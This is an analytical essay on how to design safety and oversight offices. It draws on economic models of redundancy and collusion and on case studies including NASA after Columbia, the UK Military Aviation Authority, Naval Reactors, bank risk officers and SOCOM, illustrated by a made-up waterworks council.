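Bunn warned in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that a security build-up can also weaken guards' belief that they are valued members of a team. Interviews with guards suggested that this was already happening at some American power plants. But he also pointed out that these arguments only show the need to think carefully about numbers. They don't show that extra guards would fail to improve security, as Sagan acknowledged.

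A later computer simulation supports two of Sagan's three mechanisms. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) modelled adding guards to a simple security system. Common-cause failure could make the system less secure as it grew, and shirking made it inefficient, but overcompensation alone did not make it backfire. A simulation can only show what follows from its assumptions, so it is weak evidence about how often real guard forces have these problems.

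### When agencies leave the work to each other

Relaxing can be rational. Suppose the three checkers all want to keep dangerous projects out, but each finds reading a file a tenth as bad as having nobody read it. A checker on his own would read every file, but with three, each would prefer that one of the others did it. If they can't agree on whose turn it is, the stable outcome is for each to skip a file about 32% of the time, because the chance that both of the others skip it is then a tenth. About 3.2% of the files therefore go unread. That is more than the central office misses in total, even if the three checkers never misread a file.

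Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, studies a more general version, in which a political principal decides how many agencies should have the same task. The agencies choose their own policies or how hard they work, and their aims may differ from the principal's. Ting finds that duplication can help the principal when no agency shares its aims. It helps less if even one agency has roughly the same aims as the principal, and several agencies can then do worse than one because each leaves the work to the others. The principal may also not need a second agency if it can take the task away from the first.

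This partly reverses Landau's advice. If the council has one checker it trusts, adding two more might make that checker less careful, but if it trusts none of the three, it has more reason to keep them all. The council can also reduce the temptation to leave the work to others by recording who reviewed each file and holding each checker responsible for his own misses, even when a colleague catches the problem.

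### Capture and the price of silence

A check can fail because of honest mistakes, laziness or *capture*, in which an overseer serves the interests of those it oversees. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) treats capture as a deal between two members of an organisation at the expense of a third.

In Tirole's model, the principal hires a supervisor to watch an agent. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of something the agent wants to keep secret, and sometimes finds nothing. He can hide proof but can't forge it, so his only possible lie is to say he found nothing. The principal can't safely punish him for saying this because it is often true.

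Suppose the Riverside manager saves $100,000 by secretly neglecting the works, and an inspector can prove it. The manager would pay up to $100,000 for the inspector's silence. The council can prevent the deal by offering the inspector at least that much for handing over the proof. Instead of offering cash, the manager could promise the inspector a job, or make working life more pleasant for an inspector who doesn't make trouble.

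Large rewards for inspectors are expensive and would make many councils uncomfortable. The council could instead reduce what the manager gains from secrecy. If it cut his bonus until neglect was worth only $30,000 to him, a $30,000 reward would be enough, but he would also have less reason to work hard at supplying water. Tirole concludes that such coalitions can considerably reduce the effort put into supervision and the communication within an organisation.

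The manager may also pay the inspector to stop looking. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to this case and shows that the principal can ignore the danger if supervision takes little effort and is likely to produce information. A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose the inspector values the effort of an inspection at $5,000 and finds proof half the time. The council has to raise its reward for proof from $100,000 to $110,000, because he makes two inspections, on average, for each reward. If he finds proof only one time in twenty, the reward has to double to $200,000. A council that suspects its inspectors of not looking may therefore do better to make inspection easier than to investigate them.

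### Splitting what each regulator knows

Tirole's supervisor can charge a lot because he controls everything the principal might learn. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators against Collusive Behavior*, show that dividing tasks and information among several regulators can protect against capture, even when none of them is public-spirited.

In a simplified example, the Riverside manager is hiding skipped tests and a worn-out filter. He keeps $100,000 if the council learns of neither, $40,000 if it learns of one, and nothing if it learns of both. A single inspector who can prove both can charge him up to $100,000 for silence, so the council has to offer the inspector that much to report them.

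Now suppose one inspector sees only the test records and another sees only the filters, and neither knows what the other has found. The manager would pay the records inspector up to $60,000 to hide the skipped tests if the filter inspector has nothing to report. If the filter inspector will report the filter anyway, hiding the tests saves the manager only $40,000. The records inspector doesn't know which is the case, so $40,000 is the most he can ask for and be sure the manager will accept. The filter inspector has the same problem. The council can therefore get both to report for $40,000 each, or $80,000 in total instead of $100,000.

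Laffont and Martimort say their result also depends on regulators making "safe" offers, which the firm accepts whatever its circumstances. An inspector willing to risk a refusal might ask for $60,000. The protection also disappears if the two inspectors share information and negotiate together, because they can then charge the full $100,000, as a single inspector could.

Merging the inspectors into a central office gives its head the complete picture, which is usually the purpose of the merger. But anyone who wants to suppress that picture also has more to gain when it is complete, so the council has to watch the inspectors more carefully after the merger, even though there are fewer people to watch.

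### When one strong regulator does better

Using separate inspectors is a poor choice if their findings reveal a problem only when combined. The records inspector may consider six skipped tests too few to report, and the filter inspector may think an old filter will last another year. Someone who knew about both would close the works. This failure can happen without bribery, and rewards for reporting won't fix it, because neither inspector thinks he has found anything worth reporting.

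Two regulators can also interfere with each other. Using a related model in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, Martimort (1999) finds that having two regulators instead of one lowers the private gain a firm gets from knowing more than they do, but also makes the firm's activity less efficient. He attributes governments' use of several regulators to their limited ability to commit to a policy. A council that can keep to its announced policy when a manager later asks for easier terms would have less need of a second regulator.

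One strong regulator is therefore the better choice if it makes clearly fewer mistakes than the separate checkers would together, or if false alarms are expensive. It is also better if it already wants what the council wants, since adding more checkers would mostly tempt them to leave work undone. But the council needs a way to check whether these conditions still hold. A regulator's aims can change, and after ten years as the only source of information about the works, it could probably hide the change quite easily. The council could keep the single regulator and occasionally pay an outsider to repeat a few of its inspections, which would cost far less than a second permanent office.

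### Intelligence analysis

American intelligence faced this choice after two failures that seemed to call for opposite remedies. Before the attacks of September 2001, different agencies held different parts of the evidence. The CIA knew by early 2000 that Nawaf al-Hazmi, one of the hijackers, had flown to Los Angeles, but the FBI did not start looking for him until late August 2001. In 2002 the agencies jointly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but after the invasion nobody could find the weapons or the programme.

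Intelligence agencies missed a real threat before the September 11 attacks, and greater unity might have helped them detect it. The 2002 Iraq estimate was a false alarm, even though several agencies had supposedly checked it. Its claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories relied heavily on one Iraqi defector in Germany, codenamed Curveball, who later admitted that he had lied. American analysts had not questioned him themselves. The agencies that read his reports were all relying on the same source, so their checks of the claim were not independent.

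*The Architecture of Smart Intelligence* (O'Connell, 2006) compares unified and redundant agencies in light of these failures. Overlapping agencies can correct one another and give policymakers competing views, but they cost more, and each may assume another is handling a threat. A unified agency can combine its information more easily, but an error at the top may go unchallenged. O'Connell also considers civil liberties. Agencies that can't easily pool their files may be slower to catch a terrorist, but they will also find it harder to build a file on an innocent citizen.

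She applies the same comparison to the congressional committees that oversee the agencies. The commission that investigated the attacks wanted Congress to concentrate this oversight too. Congress put a Director of National Intelligence over the agencies but largely kept its own overlapping committees. Members had an obvious interest in keeping their committees' powers, but overlap among overseers can be useful for the reasons Landau gave.

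Separate agencies can share what they know without giving one office the right to decide what it means. Camacho and Glicksman (2020), in *Differentiating Centralization and Coordination in National Intelligence after 9/11*, argue that the reforms after the attacks suffered from a failure to distinguish two questions: whether authority sits in one place or several, and whether the agencies work together or independently. The commission had blamed the failure to share information largely on poor coordination.

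But sharing can weaken the separate checks as well. Suppose three agencies each miss 10% of threats and a fifth of their misses are shared, so that together they miss 2.05%. They begin to exchange all their reports. This halves each agency's miss rate to 5%, but half of the remaining misses are now shared because the analysts all read the same material. Together they now miss 2.5%. Every agency has improved, and the country is slightly less safe. (If sharing had raised the shared part only to 40%, the country would have been slightly safer.)

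Sharing was clearly worthwhile in al-Hazmi's case, because the FBI could not have reasoned its way to a fact that only the CIA had. In Curveball's case, a second source would have been more useful than passing the reports around. It seems sensible for agencies to share facts and their sources widely, but to form their own judgements before seeing one another's.

The 2004 reform did some of this. According to Rossenwasser's *Intelligence Integration*, the act set legal standards for analytic integrity and created an ombudsperson for analysts. It also staffed the new counterterrorism centre with people from foreign intelligence, the military and law enforcement, so that someone would see both domestic and foreign evidence. Standards can help analysts resist pressure and be honest about weak sources, but they don't supply a second source.

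Having several agencies judge the evidence separately partly worked in 2002. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not think the evidence showed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The CIA believed that some aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were meant for enriching uranium, but specialists at the Energy Department doubted it. The joint estimate recorded both objections, but neither department had a veto, and the majority's view became the main finding.

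## Independence from the work being overseen

A safety office's place in the organisation matters as much as its powers. A safety officer with a veto may know about a danger and still keep quiet, because objecting would anger the person who sets his budget and decides whether he is promoted.

Suppose the council splits the water director's job in two. A head of production runs the three works and has to deliver enough water, while a safety chief oversees the testing. The safety chief could report to the head of production, to a chief executive above them both, or to an outside board.

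If she works for the head of production, she sits in his planning meetings and hears about a risky repair while the plan is still easy to change, but he also decides her pay. If she reports to the chief executive, he can hear both sides when she and the head of production disagree, but he also wants the water delivered, and she will miss some of the early conversations. Reporting to an outside board gives her the most freedom, because nobody at the works can punish her. However, the managers then have little reason to tell her anything before they must, so she may first hear of the repair after the contractor has arrived.

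As a made-up example, suppose the works plan 100 dangerous jobs in a normal year and 100 in a drought year, when the city badly needs water. The safety chief stops a job if she hears of it in time and then insists.

| She reports to | Hears in time | Insists in a normal year | Jobs stopped | Insists in a drought | Jobs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of production | 80 | 60% | 48 | 20% | 16 |
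| Chief executive | 60 | 80% | 48 | 50% | 30 |
| Outside board | 40 | 95% | 38 | 90% | 36 |

The outside board is the best choice in the drought, although it looks like the worst in the normal year. During the drought, the safety chief who works for the head of production stops only a third as many jobs as before. A council that judges the arrangement by normal years could easily decide that independence is a waste of money.

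Independence depends not only on the reporting line but also on who pays the safety staff, who can exempt a unit from a rule, and whether the checker has to prove danger or the manager has to prove safety. NASA got the other three wrong even though its chief safety official reported to the head of the agency.

### NASA's safety staff before Columbia

In February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during the launch and hit the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

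After the Challenger accident of 1986, a presidential commission recommended that NASA create a safety office whose head would report directly to the Administrator and have direct authority over safety work throughout the agency. NASA created a headquarters office that July, but its head made policy and had no direct authority over the safety staff at NASA's regional centres. Those staff got most of their funding from the programmes they were checking. GAO objected to this arrangement in 1990, when most of NASA's safety managers seemed to favour central funding, but NASA still had not changed it by 2003.

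In practice the Shuttle programme "bought" safety services from the centres, so the amount of checking depended partly on the programme's budget. One official at the Johnson Space Center in Houston held four roles across the centre, the programme and headquarters. He organised a safety review for headquarters before each launch and also advised the programme's manager on safety, so he had to give an independent assessment of his own activities.

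The programme also controlled its own exceptions. NASA kept a list of possible failures, and 4,222 of them would have caused the loss of the shuttle and its crew. About three-quarters of these had waivers, which let the shuttle fly despite them. A waiver can be reasonable, since some parts of a spacecraft have no backup and nobody can redesign them. But more than a third of the waivers had gone ten years without a review.

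While Columbia was in orbit, engineers worried about the foam asked for pictures of the damage, but programme managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that might have shown it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought this reversed the burden of proof, because people who do dangerous work should have to show that it is safe.

Who has the burden of proof can matter more than the quality of the checking. Suppose 10 of 100 doubtful cases are dangerous, and the evidence settles only half of the dangerous cases and half of the safe ones. If the checker has to prove danger, five dangerous cases go ahead. If the manager has to prove safety, none do, but 45 safe cases have to wait. Delaying a launch can be very expensive, but asking for a photograph was a small precaution by comparison.

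Safety staff attended the meetings about the foam and said very little. This may have been because they depended on the programme, or because they didn't know enough to argue. In 1996 NASA moved much of the shuttle work to a single contractor, and experienced engineers changed jobs. NASA also cut mandatory inspection points by more than half. The investigators said safety staff had to choose between approving what the programme had decided and trying to win an argument against people who almost always had more information. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the programme had the real authority.

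An overseer's independence may not help much if it doesn't know the work well, as the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel shows. Congress created the panel after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, and it advised NASA from outside the programmes. In 1996 it reviewed the new contract and found that streamlining had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, a team set up by NASA itself examined the shuttle's systems and maintenance and warned that the programme was treating past success as a reason to accept more risk. The panel was more independent than the team and gave a more reassuring assessment, though the comparison is imperfect because the team could draw on the close calls.

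### The technical authority after Columbia

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical requirements and be the only body able to waive them. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and check for itself that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board separately recommended giving the headquarters safety office line authority over all the Shuttle programme's safety staff.

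Control of the requirements matters because an inspector can only compare the work with a standard. If the head of production at the waterworks can classify cracks in a filter as normal wear, an honest inspector will report that cracked filters meet the standard. Something similar happened with the foam, which had come off so often without causing a disaster that managers came to treat it as a maintenance problem.

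NASA first gave the new authority to individual experts, whom it called warrant holders. One might be responsible for the orbiter, and another for an engineering discipline across the whole agency. NASA paid them from a common fund, so they did not depend on any programme. A warrant holder had the same standing as a programme manager on questions of human safety, and headquarters settled disagreements between the two. The programme manager still controlled the budget and schedule.

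In 2006 a new Administrator, Michael Griffin, moved the authority into the engineering departments of the centres. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, the Administrator now delegates it to three senior officials, for engineering, safety and health. They usually delegate it to the director of each centre, who delegates it to named people. These people are still funded from outside the programmes. Before a flight, the technical authority certifies that the requirements are good enough, the programme manager certifies that the programme has met them, and the safety office certifies that the manager is right.

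This arrangement gives up some independence in exchange for knowledge. The engineers who hold the authority work among the people who build the spacecraft, so they are more likely to hear about a problem early, but also more likely to be friends with whoever caused it. The Administrator still has the final say in every dispute, and has to explain launch delays to Congress and the White House. This role corresponds to the chief executive in the waterworks example, not the outside board.

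The separation of roles lapsed in some places. GAO's *NASA Human Space Exploration* (2017) examined how NASA was combining a new rocket, a crew capsule and their ground systems for missions beyond low-Earth orbit. Two officials who served as technical authorities for engineering and safety also held programme jobs in the same areas, where they were responsible for resources. GAO warned that cost and schedule pressure could impair their independence, and recalled what investigators had said about Columbia.

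NASA replied that people understood the arrangement and that it had worked. Officials also believed that their streamlined management of the three programmes saved money. This defence had some merit, because GAO had identified a conflict of interest rather than a particular bad decision. However, NASA expected more technical disputes as it began to assemble and test the spacecraft, and it agreed to split the jobs. It split the engineering jobs in February 2018 and the safety jobs in March 2019. Evidently, an organisation can forget within about a decade why it separated two roles, particularly when combining them saves money.

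The shuttle's 22 safe flights after Columbia are only weak evidence that the reform reduced the risk. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights. If the risk had stayed the same, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been about 67%.

Some NASA employees valued the technical authority enough to defend it publicly. Stand Up for Science's *The NASA Voyager Declaration*, a formal dissent by staff in July 2025, opposed changes to the technical authority "driven by anything other than safety and mission assurance". Someone at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center told CNN that the system lets people raise serious technical disagreements without going through their own project manager. The person asked to remain anonymous for fear of retribution, which suggests that the system didn't make everyone feel safe.

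NASA announced in February 2026 that the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's latest annual report named technical authority as one of several connected problems behind the agency's biggest challenges. The panel wanted the authority to have assured independence from cost and schedule pressure, according to Military Aerospace's *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*. It also asked for consistent standards, enough resources and lasting support from NASA's leaders.

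The panel's best example was the 2024 test flight of Boeing's Starliner, a spacecraft that NASA was buying largely as a service. Starliner lost five thrusters and, for a time, some of its control near the International Space Station. According to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*, NASA never declared a mishap or a serious close call, and staff at NASA and Boeing became confused about who could decide what. The panel called this a "diffusion of safety accountability". After the Columbia disaster, investigators had asked for an independent body to decide what counted as an anomaly, but twenty years later NASA still had trouble labelling an obvious one as such.

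The panel thought the service contract had discouraged NASA from asserting its own responsibility for the crew. NASA was also losing experienced people quickly. SpaceQ reports that the agency's workforce was on course to fall to about 15,000 by the end of 2026, the smallest since 1960. Engineers who are free to object may still miss problems if they have no time to study the spacecraft.

### The Nimrod and Britain's single regulator

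Britain responded to a military air accident by creating a single regulator. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft was lost over Afghanistan after a fire on board. Airforce Technology reports that 14 service personnel died. An independent review led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave reported in October 2009. FlightGlobal's *UK Military Aviation Authority boss outlines safety* says the review exposed critical design flaws in the aircraft and blamed the Ministry of Defence's "leadership, culture and priorities".

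Three organisations shared responsibility for the Nimrod's safety. BAE Systems, which had taken over the manufacturer's role, prepared the *safety case* for the ministry's Nimrod project team. The safety case was a set of documents meant to show that the aircraft's dangers were under control. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, served as independent adviser, with the project team as its customer. The review criticised all three and found that QinetiQ had approved work when it should not have. The outside adviser provided no protection, perhaps because it depended on the people whose work it was judging.

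Regulation was also divided among several organisations across the ministry until the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) took over on 1 April 2010, according to DefenceTalk's *New Military Aviation Authority begins work* (2010). Atherton (2014), in *The UK Military Aviation Authority (MAA)*, gives it a staff of 250, of whom 60% came from the armed forces. A three-star officer runs it and is accountable to the defence secretary. He is therefore outside the chains of command responsible for flying and buying the aircraft, but he is still part of the ministry.

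The reform also clarified who was responsible for safety within the armed services. Each service had to name *duty holders*, people personally responsible for the safety of flying, at three levels from the top of the service down to the unit. Those who delegated this authority had to understand that they remained responsible themselves. The MAA could set rules, audit the duty holders and order immediate action on an aircraft, but it did not take over their job, so a duty holder can't easily claim that safety was the regulator's responsibility.

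Engineers in airworthiness posts also got a direct line to the MAA that bypasses their own commanders. This is an easy way to give an outside office some of the early knowledge it would otherwise lack. At the waterworks, a similar line would let a chemist at Riverside telephone the safety chief without asking the manager first.

The government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, and Haddon-Cave (2009), in *Nimrod Review*, welcomed its response. Toy (2014), in *5 years on from Haddon-Cave*, lists among the rejected recommendations a proposal that the MAA itself should authorise each type of aircraft to enter service and set the limits within which it may fly. The individual services kept that job. The MAA could write the general rules and audit how people applied them, but the service that wanted to use a particular aircraft made the first decision about it. This arrangement has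 the advantage of keeping the decision near the people who know the aircraft, but it gives the MAA less control over individual decisions than the Columbia investigators wanted for NASA's technical authority.

The MAA's first director general, Air Marshal Timo Anderson, told FlightGlobal that his staff had done in 12 months what would once have taken 18 to 24, but he was judging his own organisation. Haddon-Cave had asked for an independent audit, and the first took place in 2012. The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* found that duty holders fully understood the regulator's role and recognised its independence and authority. Duty holders also found the new rules shorter and easier to use, though the first batch had given them a lot of work.

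Resources were the weakest part of the MAA's independence. Haddon-Cave had wanted its money, staff and buildings to be protected. The government agreed only "in principle", and the MAA had to seek its budget through the ministry's ordinary planning process. The auditors found that it had never reached its full number of staff. It had the legal right to know about every reported incident, but because it had too few people and other work came first, its team for safety reports had not been able to make full use of the information in the reporting system.

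The review had recommended a site entirely separate from the organisations that buy and operate aircraft, but the MAA put most of its people at Abbey Wood in Bristol, which is also the headquarters of the ministry's equipment organisation. Sharing a site probably makes it easier for MAA staff to hear about problems but harder for them to stay detached. The MAA External Audit Panel reported the location without objecting to it.

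One duty holder also told the auditors they were concerned about how long an audit report had taken to reach the unit it covered. The MAA addressed such reports to senior officers and expected them to produce a plan, which it then tracked. This makes the right person answerable, but a squadron could meanwhile keep making the mistake the auditors had found. An independent office needs a quick way to tell units what it has learned, as well as a formal way to criticise their superiors.

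The first panel recommended another audit to check how the MAA had responded, and *Military Aviation Authority (MAA) external audit panel (MEAP) report 2014* records that auditors returned for two weeks in November 2014. They again checked whether the ministry had implemented the review, which is much easier to establish than whether flying became safer. The audits support the claim that people now knew who was responsible, which was one of the review's main aims.

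### Naval Reactors

The strongest case against separating safety from the work is the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, known as Naval Reactors. It belongs jointly to the Navy and the Department of Energy. One director is responsible for the reactors from research and design through training and operation to disposal. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in 2003 that the Navy's reactors had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident. (One reactor running for one year is a reactor-year.)

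That record is impressive and rules out a high accident rate, but it cannot show that the arrangement is perfect. If accidents had happened at an average rate of one every 1,800 reactor-years, there would still have been about a 5% chance of seeing none in 5,500. At that rate, a fleet of 100 reactors would have an accident about every 18 years.

Naval Reactors has more separation than its organisation chart suggests. The fleet operates the ships from day to day, within limits set by an independent division of Naval Reactors. The director doesn't command the ships and isn't responsible for getting them to sea on time. On safety questions, the people in charge of technical standards and money are separate from the programme managers, who have to worry about cost and schedule. NASA's Shuttle programme put all of these responsibilities under one manager. Separating safety from the schedule may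 matter more than separating it from engineering.

The director serves for at least eight years. A long term makes it harder for an impatient superior to remove a director who objects, and it makes the director more likely to still be in office when the consequences of a decision appear. Suppose a neglected filter at the waterworks has a 10% chance of failing each year. A chief who stays for two years has an 81% chance of leaving before it fails, compared with 43% for one who stays for eight. The short-serving chief can save money by neglecting the filter, and a successor will probably have to deal with the failure.

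Belonging to two departments may also help, since neither the Navy nor the Department of Energy can reorganise the programme without the other noticing. This arrangement could confuse responsibility in a different organisation, but at Naval Reactors it is clear who decides because a single director is in charge on both sides.

The programme also tries to create internally the disagreement that an outside checker would bring. Leaders encourage minority opinions, and if nobody offers one, management has to examine the decision critically itself. Contractors submit written, peer-reviewed technical recommendations, which headquarters is not supposed to influence. The programme records the reason for every technical requirement, which makes it harder for a later manager to drop a rule because it looks pointless. Senior headquarters staff regularly take jobs in the field. NASA had no equivalent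 for several of these practices, and it relied heavily on briefing slides where the Navy expected a formal report.

These substitutes depend heavily on the director. A director who punished bad news would control nearly everything that outsiders could learn about the reactors, and would be hard to remove. The programme's reputation also didn't prevent the exam cheating at Charleston. An organisation can't acquire the Navy's habits by merging its safety office with its engineers, and one that copies only the merger may end up more like the Shuttle programme.

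The Navy uses a more conventional separation in SUBSAFE, a programme to prevent flooding that it created two months after the submarine Thresher was lost in 1963. A programme manager who wants to depart from a SUBSAFE requirement needs approval from both the organisation that owns the requirement and the one that verifies compliance. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought that SUBSAFE had also proved its value. The Navy has therefore had good results with two different structures, and in both, the manager under pressure to finish the ship cannot waive a safety rule alone.

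Its third model was the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit company that checks rockets for the US Air Force. The company is outside the launch programme and free of its cost and schedule pressures, yet its engineers follow each rocket from design to flight. It employed about 2,200 technical staff and had its own laboratories. More money can therefore partly overcome an outside board's usual disadvantage, which is that it hears about problems too late. A council that paid the safety chief to attend every planning meeting could get much of the early knowledge without making her report to the head of production.

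Launches with this kind of checking failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector. Some of that difference may come from the rockets and from how much the Air Force spent on them. The investigators also picked all three examples for their good safety records, so the examples are weaker evidence about the effect of structure.

### Risk officers in banks

Banks allow a broader comparison, because many faced the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 with different arrangements for overseeing risk. A bank's *chief risk officer* oversees the lending and trading that make its money, so the officer's position is much like that of the safety chief at the waterworks.

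Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of how strong and independent this oversight was at US bank holding companies, the firms that own banks. A company scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was a senior executive, and if the officer's pay was closer to the chief executive's. The experience and activity of the board's risk committee also counted. Companies that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans, a lower risk of extreme losses, and better operating results and stock returns during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with a lower risk of extreme losses and a higher return on assets in the next.

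Most of the index measures the officer's importance, which is related to independence but not the same thing. A well-paid executive may find it easier to contradict a trader, unless their pay depends on the bank's profits.

In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) tested whether banks' results were related to whom the chief risk officer reported to. Banks where the officer reported directly to the board had significantly better stock returns and return on equity in the crisis, mostly in the sense of smaller losses, than those where the officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. More familiar measures of good governance, such as board independence, mostly had no clear relationship with the results, or a negative one. Independent directors may be of little use if the person who knows about the risks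 speaks only to the chief executive.

Neither study could assign reporting lines at random, and cautious banks may choose stronger risk offices. Suppose half of all banks are cautious and lose 10% in a crisis, the other half are bold and lose 30%, and the reporting line makes no difference to either. If 80% of the cautious banks and 20% of the bold ones have a risk officer who reports to the board, banks with that reporting line will lose 14% on average and the others 26%, so the reporting line will appear to reduce losses by 12 percentage points.

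Following the same companies for many years, as Ellul and Yerramilli also did, partly solves this, because a company that was always cautious can be compared with itself over time. But a board that becomes nervous may strengthen the risk office and cut back on risky loans in the same year, which would make the office look responsible for the cut. Stock returns are also a limited measure of safety, because shareholders don't bear all the losses when a bank fails.

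After the crisis, US regulators required the chief risk officer of a large bank holding company to report both to the chief executive and to the board's risk committee. The officer can then hear about plans early from the chief executive and take objections to the committee. Because the rule applies only above a certain size, comparing companies just above and just below the threshold would be a fairer test of this arrangement than comparing companies that chose their own. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the larger companies also had to follow other new safety rules.

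## Whether one answerable official improves outside accountability

A risk officer can report to a bank's board for years without much effect if nobody on the board asks questions. Supporters of central offices say that putting one official in charge makes the questioning easier. When many people contribute to a harm, a council or parliament can't work out whom to blame, so nobody is penalised. If one named official is responsible, it can call that person in, demand an explanation and impose a penalty. Expecting this should make officials more careful.

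The argument for having one answerable official assumes that, when a unit fails, the official knew what it was doing and had the power to change it. It also assumes that the outside body holding the official to account hears about the failure, which is doubtful if the official controls what that body hears.

### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) named the *problem of many hands*, the difficulty of assigning moral responsibility when many officials contribute to a government's decisions. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to judge each official by whether they helped to cause the outcome and acted knowingly and freely.

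Thompson, who named the problem, therefore rejected the solution that a central office seems to offer. Suppose a shift worker at Riverside skipped a test because the manager had told everyone to hurry, and a clerk at city hall filed a resident's complaint without reading it. If the water director resigns, the worker, manager and clerk can carry on as before. Thompson would want the council to ask what each of the four did and knew. The director might deserve some blame, perhaps for ignoring earlier warnings, but not just because she holds the office.

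Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, also argue that people are too quick to conclude that no individual is responsible. In a related paper, they distinguish a *responsibility void*, where nobody is responsible for an outcome, from *fragmented responsibility*, where different people are responsible for different parts of it. Responsibility in the Riverside case is fragmented, and a good investigator could work out who was responsible for what without a director. The case of the GPS satellites that arrived years before their user equipment is closer to a void, because nobody had the job of coordinating the two. Appointing someone to that job creates the missing responsibility. The case for a single answerable official is therefore stronger for gaps between units than for misconduct inside one of them.

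Penalising the director without proof of personal fault also has a practical purpose. If she can always escape a penalty by saying she didn't know about a failure, she has a reason not to look for one. But a penalty for anything that goes wrong also gives her a reason to hide failures. Suppose that admitting to skipped tests costs her a $20,000 bonus, while hiding them costs her $60,000 if the council finds out. She loses less on average by hiding them whenever the chance of discovery is below one in three.

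### The director as gatekeeper

That chance depends on whether the council has other sources. A central office can easily become a *gatekeeper*, an office that information about the units must pass through before outsiders see it. This can happen without bad intentions, since councils often appoint a director because they want one person to contact.

Suppose three employees know about each serious fault, and each has a 30% chance of telling the council. The council then hears from at least one of them 66% of the time. Without a director, it works out who was responsible in a quarter of the cases it hears about. With a director whose duties are clear, it does so in 80%. She reports 80% of her managers' faults but only 10% of her own. (All these numbers are invented.)

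| Arrangement | Council hears of a manager's fault | Someone answers for it | Council hears of the director's own fault | She answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three managers and no director | 66% | 16% | – | – |
| Director, and staff can also talk to the council | 93% | 75% | 69% | 55% |
| Director, and staff must go through her | 80% | 64% | 10% | 8% |

Having a named director improves outside accountability a great deal, even when she is a gatekeeper. Closing the other channel makes the managers only slightly less accountable, but it means the director barely has to answer for her own mistakes. A council that judged her by how firmly she dealt with her managers would hardly notice this change.

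The table probably understates the difference, because a director who expects her staff to talk has more reason to speak first. She would be foolish to hide the skipped tests if each employee has a 30% chance of telling the council. But if she frightens them until each has a 10% chance, the council has only a 27% chance of hearing from at least one of them, and hiding the skipped tests becomes the better choice.

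### US Special Operations Command

Congress has tried to make one civilian answerable for America's special forces. In 1986, six years after the failed hostage rescue in Iran, it created US Special Operations Command (SOCOM), which trains and equips special forces from four military services. According to GAO's *Special Operations Forces* (2026), SOCOM is one of two combatant commands with their own legal authority to buy equipment. SOCOM accounts for about 3% of the military's forces and less than 2% of the defence budget.

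A civilian secretary has authority over purchases in the Army, Navy and Air Force, but at SOCOM a serving officer has it. Congress had created a civilian post alongside the command, the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Special Operations and Low-Intensity Conflict, to supervise special operations. It strengthened the post in the defence authorisation act for 2017 because it wanted a civilian to oversee SOCOM and argue for its needs, much as a service secretary does. The administrative chain of command now runs from the Secretary of Defense through the assistant secretary to the SOCOM commander. The act left military operations outside this chain, and the commander kept authority over purchases.

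Congress can therefore ask the assistant secretary whether SOCOM's purchases fit the budget, but somebody else decides what to buy. Unlike a service secretary, the assistant secretary can't give orders to the official who runs purchasing.

The Pentagon implemented the reform slowly. In 2018 it drew up 87 actions to carry out the law, and GAO reported in 2019 that it had completed 56. By September 2023 the office had 56 staff but needed between 80 and 94, according to GAO's *Special Operations Forces*, and its plan for 2024 aimed for only 69. SOF News' *GAO Report* says some members of Congress thought the Pentagon had not gone far enough. In 2024 Congress ordered the department to finish implementing the reform by December 2025, including by setting rules on which meetings the assistant secretary's staff could attend.

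The department had not finished when GAO reported in June 2026. Only two posts in the office were dedicated to monitoring SOCOM's purchases. The staff followed 11 of more than 80 unclassified programmes and depended on SOCOM for much of their information. In February 2025 they asked to attend a briefing on a programme that the assistant secretary had marked for special attention. SOCOM's head of acquisition refused, having split the monthly review in two and closed the second part to everyone except SOCOM's own programme executives. That November, SOCOM held a two-day meeting with contractors about problems with the Armed Overwatch aircraft programme, and the assistant secretary's staff heard about it only afterwards.

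SOCOM said the first part of the monthly review gave the assistant secretary's staff the same information as before, and that the talks with contractors were too sensitive for a wider audience. Both explanations are plausible. If outsiders attend every meeting, people may save difficult subjects for another one. But the assistant secretary can't give Congress a reliable account of the problems with Armed Overwatch if SOCOM decides which discussions of them the staff may hear.

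The staff also use a SOCOM online portal to answer some of Congress's questions. GAO examined nine programmes, and none routinely kept its latest total cost there. Congress could therefore question the right official and get an honest but outdated figure. SOCOM admitted that some of the data was out of date and said it was moving to a new system.

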